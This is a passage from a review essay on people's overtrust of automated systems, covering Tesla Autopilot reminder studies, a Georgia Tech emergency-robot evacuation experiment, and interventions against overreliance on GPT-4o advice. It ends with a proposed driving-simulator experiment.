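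Zhang, Tong and colleagues say the cause of the increase remains unclear. People may have fallen into a habit or come to trust the AI more. Participants also complained about having so many sessions, so splitting up the work may not have made it less tiring. Because the AI was 80% accurate throughout, the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a decline in its accuracy.

Despite its title, *From Overtrust to Distrust* doesn't test a decline either. In a simulated Level 3 car, 26 students tapped targets on a tablet and responded to four takeover requests. Their trust rose at first and then levelled off. Takeover times showed no significant change, but the data are compatible with drivers being anywhere from 0.2 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower on the last request than on the first. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 14 metres in half a second. The researchers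 had told drivers to respond as quickly as possible, which left little chance for habit to slow them down.

The paper presents the rise in trust as calibration, partly because drivers who began with low trust gained more than those who began with high trust (1.37 points against 0.69 on a seven-point scale). But the researchers grouped drivers by their first rating. Some will have given an unusually low rating by chance, and their next rating would tend to be higher even if nothing had changed. The car's reliability also never changed, so drivers had no change in performance to adjust their trust to.

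### A month with attention reminders

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed drivers for much longer. The researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, recorded 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, requires the driver to keep her hands on the wheel. When it detects no turning force, it flashes a reminder. If she doesn't respond, it adds sounds, then slows the car and locks her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

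Between the first and fourth weeks, reminders that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, drivers spent more time with no hands on the wheel (up 33 percentage points) and more time looking away from both the road and the car's display (up 9 points). After a reminder ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than in the first week.

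The drivers had learned to answer the signal, which is signal compliance, while paying less attention to the road around the time it appeared. Counting only the escalated reminders would suggest that they had become more careful. IIHS president David Harkey said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that if drivers' training suggests that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that.

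However, the drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the system did something unpleasant. They also had little reason to change in response to many of the reminders. The sensor detects turning force rather than touch, so in 52% of the first-stage cases that the researchers could code, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Drivers silenced 126 reminders with another part of the body, such as a knee.

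The study is therefore evidence that drivers adapt to a safeguard, but it doesn't test whether they keep following a car that has become unreliable. It also had no comparison group without reminders, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Research on Volvo's partial automation system suggests that repetition affects some drivers more than others. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning. In a later Volvo study, IIHS found that one group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout the month, which habit can't easily explain because the inattention was there from the start.

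### The emergency robot

The best-known evidence for obedience to a machine comes from a mock fire at Georgia Tech, which Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's news release *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some, it first entered the wrong room and went round in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter.

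All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot, although it had just guided half of them badly. Robinette told R&D World that of the study's 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Some followed even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The group that had been guided badly had only 13 people, so the true rate of following after such a failure could be as low as 75%, which would still be high.

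GTRI's researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure". Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* (2014) combined 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give someone what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 740 participants, 43.6% continued to the maximum. Obedience varied with how directive and legitimate the experimenter was and how far away he stood. If people obey robots for similar reasons, fewer should follow a robot with a plain label than one marked "Emergency Guide Robot". GTRI describes only one label, so its account doesn't show whether the label makes a difference.

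Time pressure may also have stopped people from thinking about the robot's record. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner argues that people in emergencies tend to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner asked online participants to escape virtual mazes, either to earn a bonus for speed or to survive a simulated emergency. Reported trust fell by 53% when the robot guided them badly, and most people who didn't trust it declined its help in the next maze.

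The mazes differed from the fire in ways that may have made people more critical. Before each maze, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted the robot's help, which gave them a moment to think. The researchers had also chosen failures that were easy to notice. In a pilot study, some people had followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except near the exit. These people hadn't yet realised the robot had failed, though they may have looked obedient.

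Another possibility is that the volunteers didn't believe they were in danger. People in a university study may assume that the researchers won't let them get hurt, and that following the robot is part of the task. If so, they were deferring to the researchers more than to the robot. Wagner warns that laboratory results may not show how people react in a real emergency. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same line of research, acknowledges how hard it is to stage a realistic emergency.

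Following the robot may have been sensible, since the smoke was in the hallway participants had come through and an emergency robot might have known a safer way out. Wagner told GTRI that people seem to think such robots "know more about the world than they really do". That would be blanket trust in the robot's knowledge, which doesn't require belief in its authority.

Other experiments suggest that people do not have a general tendency to obey robots. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that when a simulated crowd ran towards a different exit from the robot's, most people followed the crowd, as they did in Nayyar and colleagues' experiment with robot messages. *Asch Meets HRI* (2023) describes a study in which people stopped going along with a group of robots once the robots had lost credibility. According to *Social influence under uncertainty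 in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021), people typically conform to robots only when they are unsure what to do. Someone who opens a door onto smoke is very unsure, so uncertainty fits the mock fire results at least as well as obedience does.

A robot can also persuade people to follow it again after it makes a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises to do better and extra reasons to trust the robot on 319 people in a simulated evacuation. All three could repair trust if they came when the robot asked people to follow it again, but not if they came straight after the mistake. A reason given at the moment of decision can therefore regain people's trust even when the robot has not improved.

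### Attempts to interrupt compliance

If people follow a system out of habit or to save effort, making them pause should help. It did in Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, where the pauses recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three interventions for language-model advice on 400 people. Each person answered two hard law-school test questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good. One group saw plain advice, and another also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third saw the advice with the words the model was least certain of highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out which answer it supported.

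The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the law-school questions when it differed from their own. d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) were recalculated from the published rates.

| Advice | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
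| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

People accepted wrong advice less often with all three interventions, although the drop was only borderline significant for the disclaimer. The highlights and implicit answers also seem to have made people warier of right advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), but the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and the disclaimer had no such effect on the jar estimates. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

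The ratio can also rise when people accept less advice overall without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.2 and a d′ of 0.5. If she accepts only 50% and 31%, her d′ stays the same but the ratio rises to 1.6. The disclaimer result is more encouraging because people also accepted slightly more of the right advice.

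The jar experiment is a clear example of people becoming more reluctant to use advice without getting better at choosing which advice to use. Overreliance fell sharply when people had to finish the calculation themselves, with the share who moved at all towards harmful advice dropping from 85% to 57%. But the share who moved towards helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%. A recalculation of d′, which measures how well people distinguished helpful from harmful advice, shows that it hardly changed (0.30 to 0.26).

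A general drop in acceptance isn't calibration, because people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a person accepts 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. She gets 83 questions right, 81 by accepting right answers and 2 by rejecting wrong ones. An intervention that lowers both rates by 20 points cuts her overreliance, the share of wrong answers she accepts, to 60%. But her score falls to 67, because she rejects 18 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones. Similarly, a driver who became less trusting in general would start overriding the car when it brakes for real obstacles.

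Highlights and implicit answers also made people spend significantly longer on the advice, and highlights lowered their ratings of its accuracy and helpfulness. Spending longer didn't reliably lead to better choices, since the disclaimer added little time but did best on the law-school questions. On those questions, people across all groups gained more confidence when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. Bo and colleagues warn that the disclaimer may stop working as people get used to it, since it appears whether or not the advice is wrong.

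### A driving experiment that combines the tests

A simulator experiment could separate these causes and test the three views of explanations together. Drivers would supervise a Level 2 car in four sessions on different days. The car would brake 40 times per session, and drivers could override it each time by pressing the accelerator. At first, one braking in ten would be for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. Halfway through the fourth session, this would rise to one in two without announcement. Drivers would discover each mistake as they passed the harmless object.

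A chime would sound a few seconds before every braking. One group would hear only the chime. Another would also hear an empty explanation ("I am braking because I need to slow down"), and a third would hear a real one ("stationary car ahead" or "small object ahead"). Some brakings would happen in fog, where drivers can't see the obstacle in time to check. At the end, the researchers would switch off all the messages for another set of brakings, half of them false.

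| Measurement | If explanations align trust with performance | If explanations win agreement | If explanations help by making checking easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Real messages lead to more overriding of false brakings but not of correct ones | Real and empty messages lead to less overriding of both | Same as for aligned trust, with more looking at the named object |
| Fog | Real messages still help, because drivers have learned which ones to doubt | Both kinds of message still reduce overriding | Real messages no longer help |
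| After reliability drops | Drivers with real messages adjust sooner and report that the car has got worse | Drivers with either kind of message adjust later than those with only a chime | Drivers with real messages catch more errors, but only where they can see |
| Messages switched off | Drivers who had real messages keep their advantage | The extra agreement fades | The advantage disappears |

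To test for habit, the researchers would need another group who spent the same number of hours driving the simulator by hand before first using the unreliable car. If the experienced drivers overrode fewer false brakings than these newcomers, even after several mistakes in a row, their history with the car would be the likely reason. To test for obedience, the researchers could tell half the drivers in each group that the car had an official safety certificate and the other half that it was a student prototype, and show everyone the same record of its performance. Drivers who looked straight at the bag and later said the braking was a mistake would be showing obedience if they overrode it less often when told the car was certified.

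The experiment would have to be larger than most simulator studies. Researchers would need about 35 drivers in each message group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that overrides 40% of the false brakings after the drop and one that overrides 60%. This assumes ten such brakings per driver and a correlation of 0.3 between one driver's responses. The three message groups alone would need about 105 people, and the tests for habit and obedience would need more.
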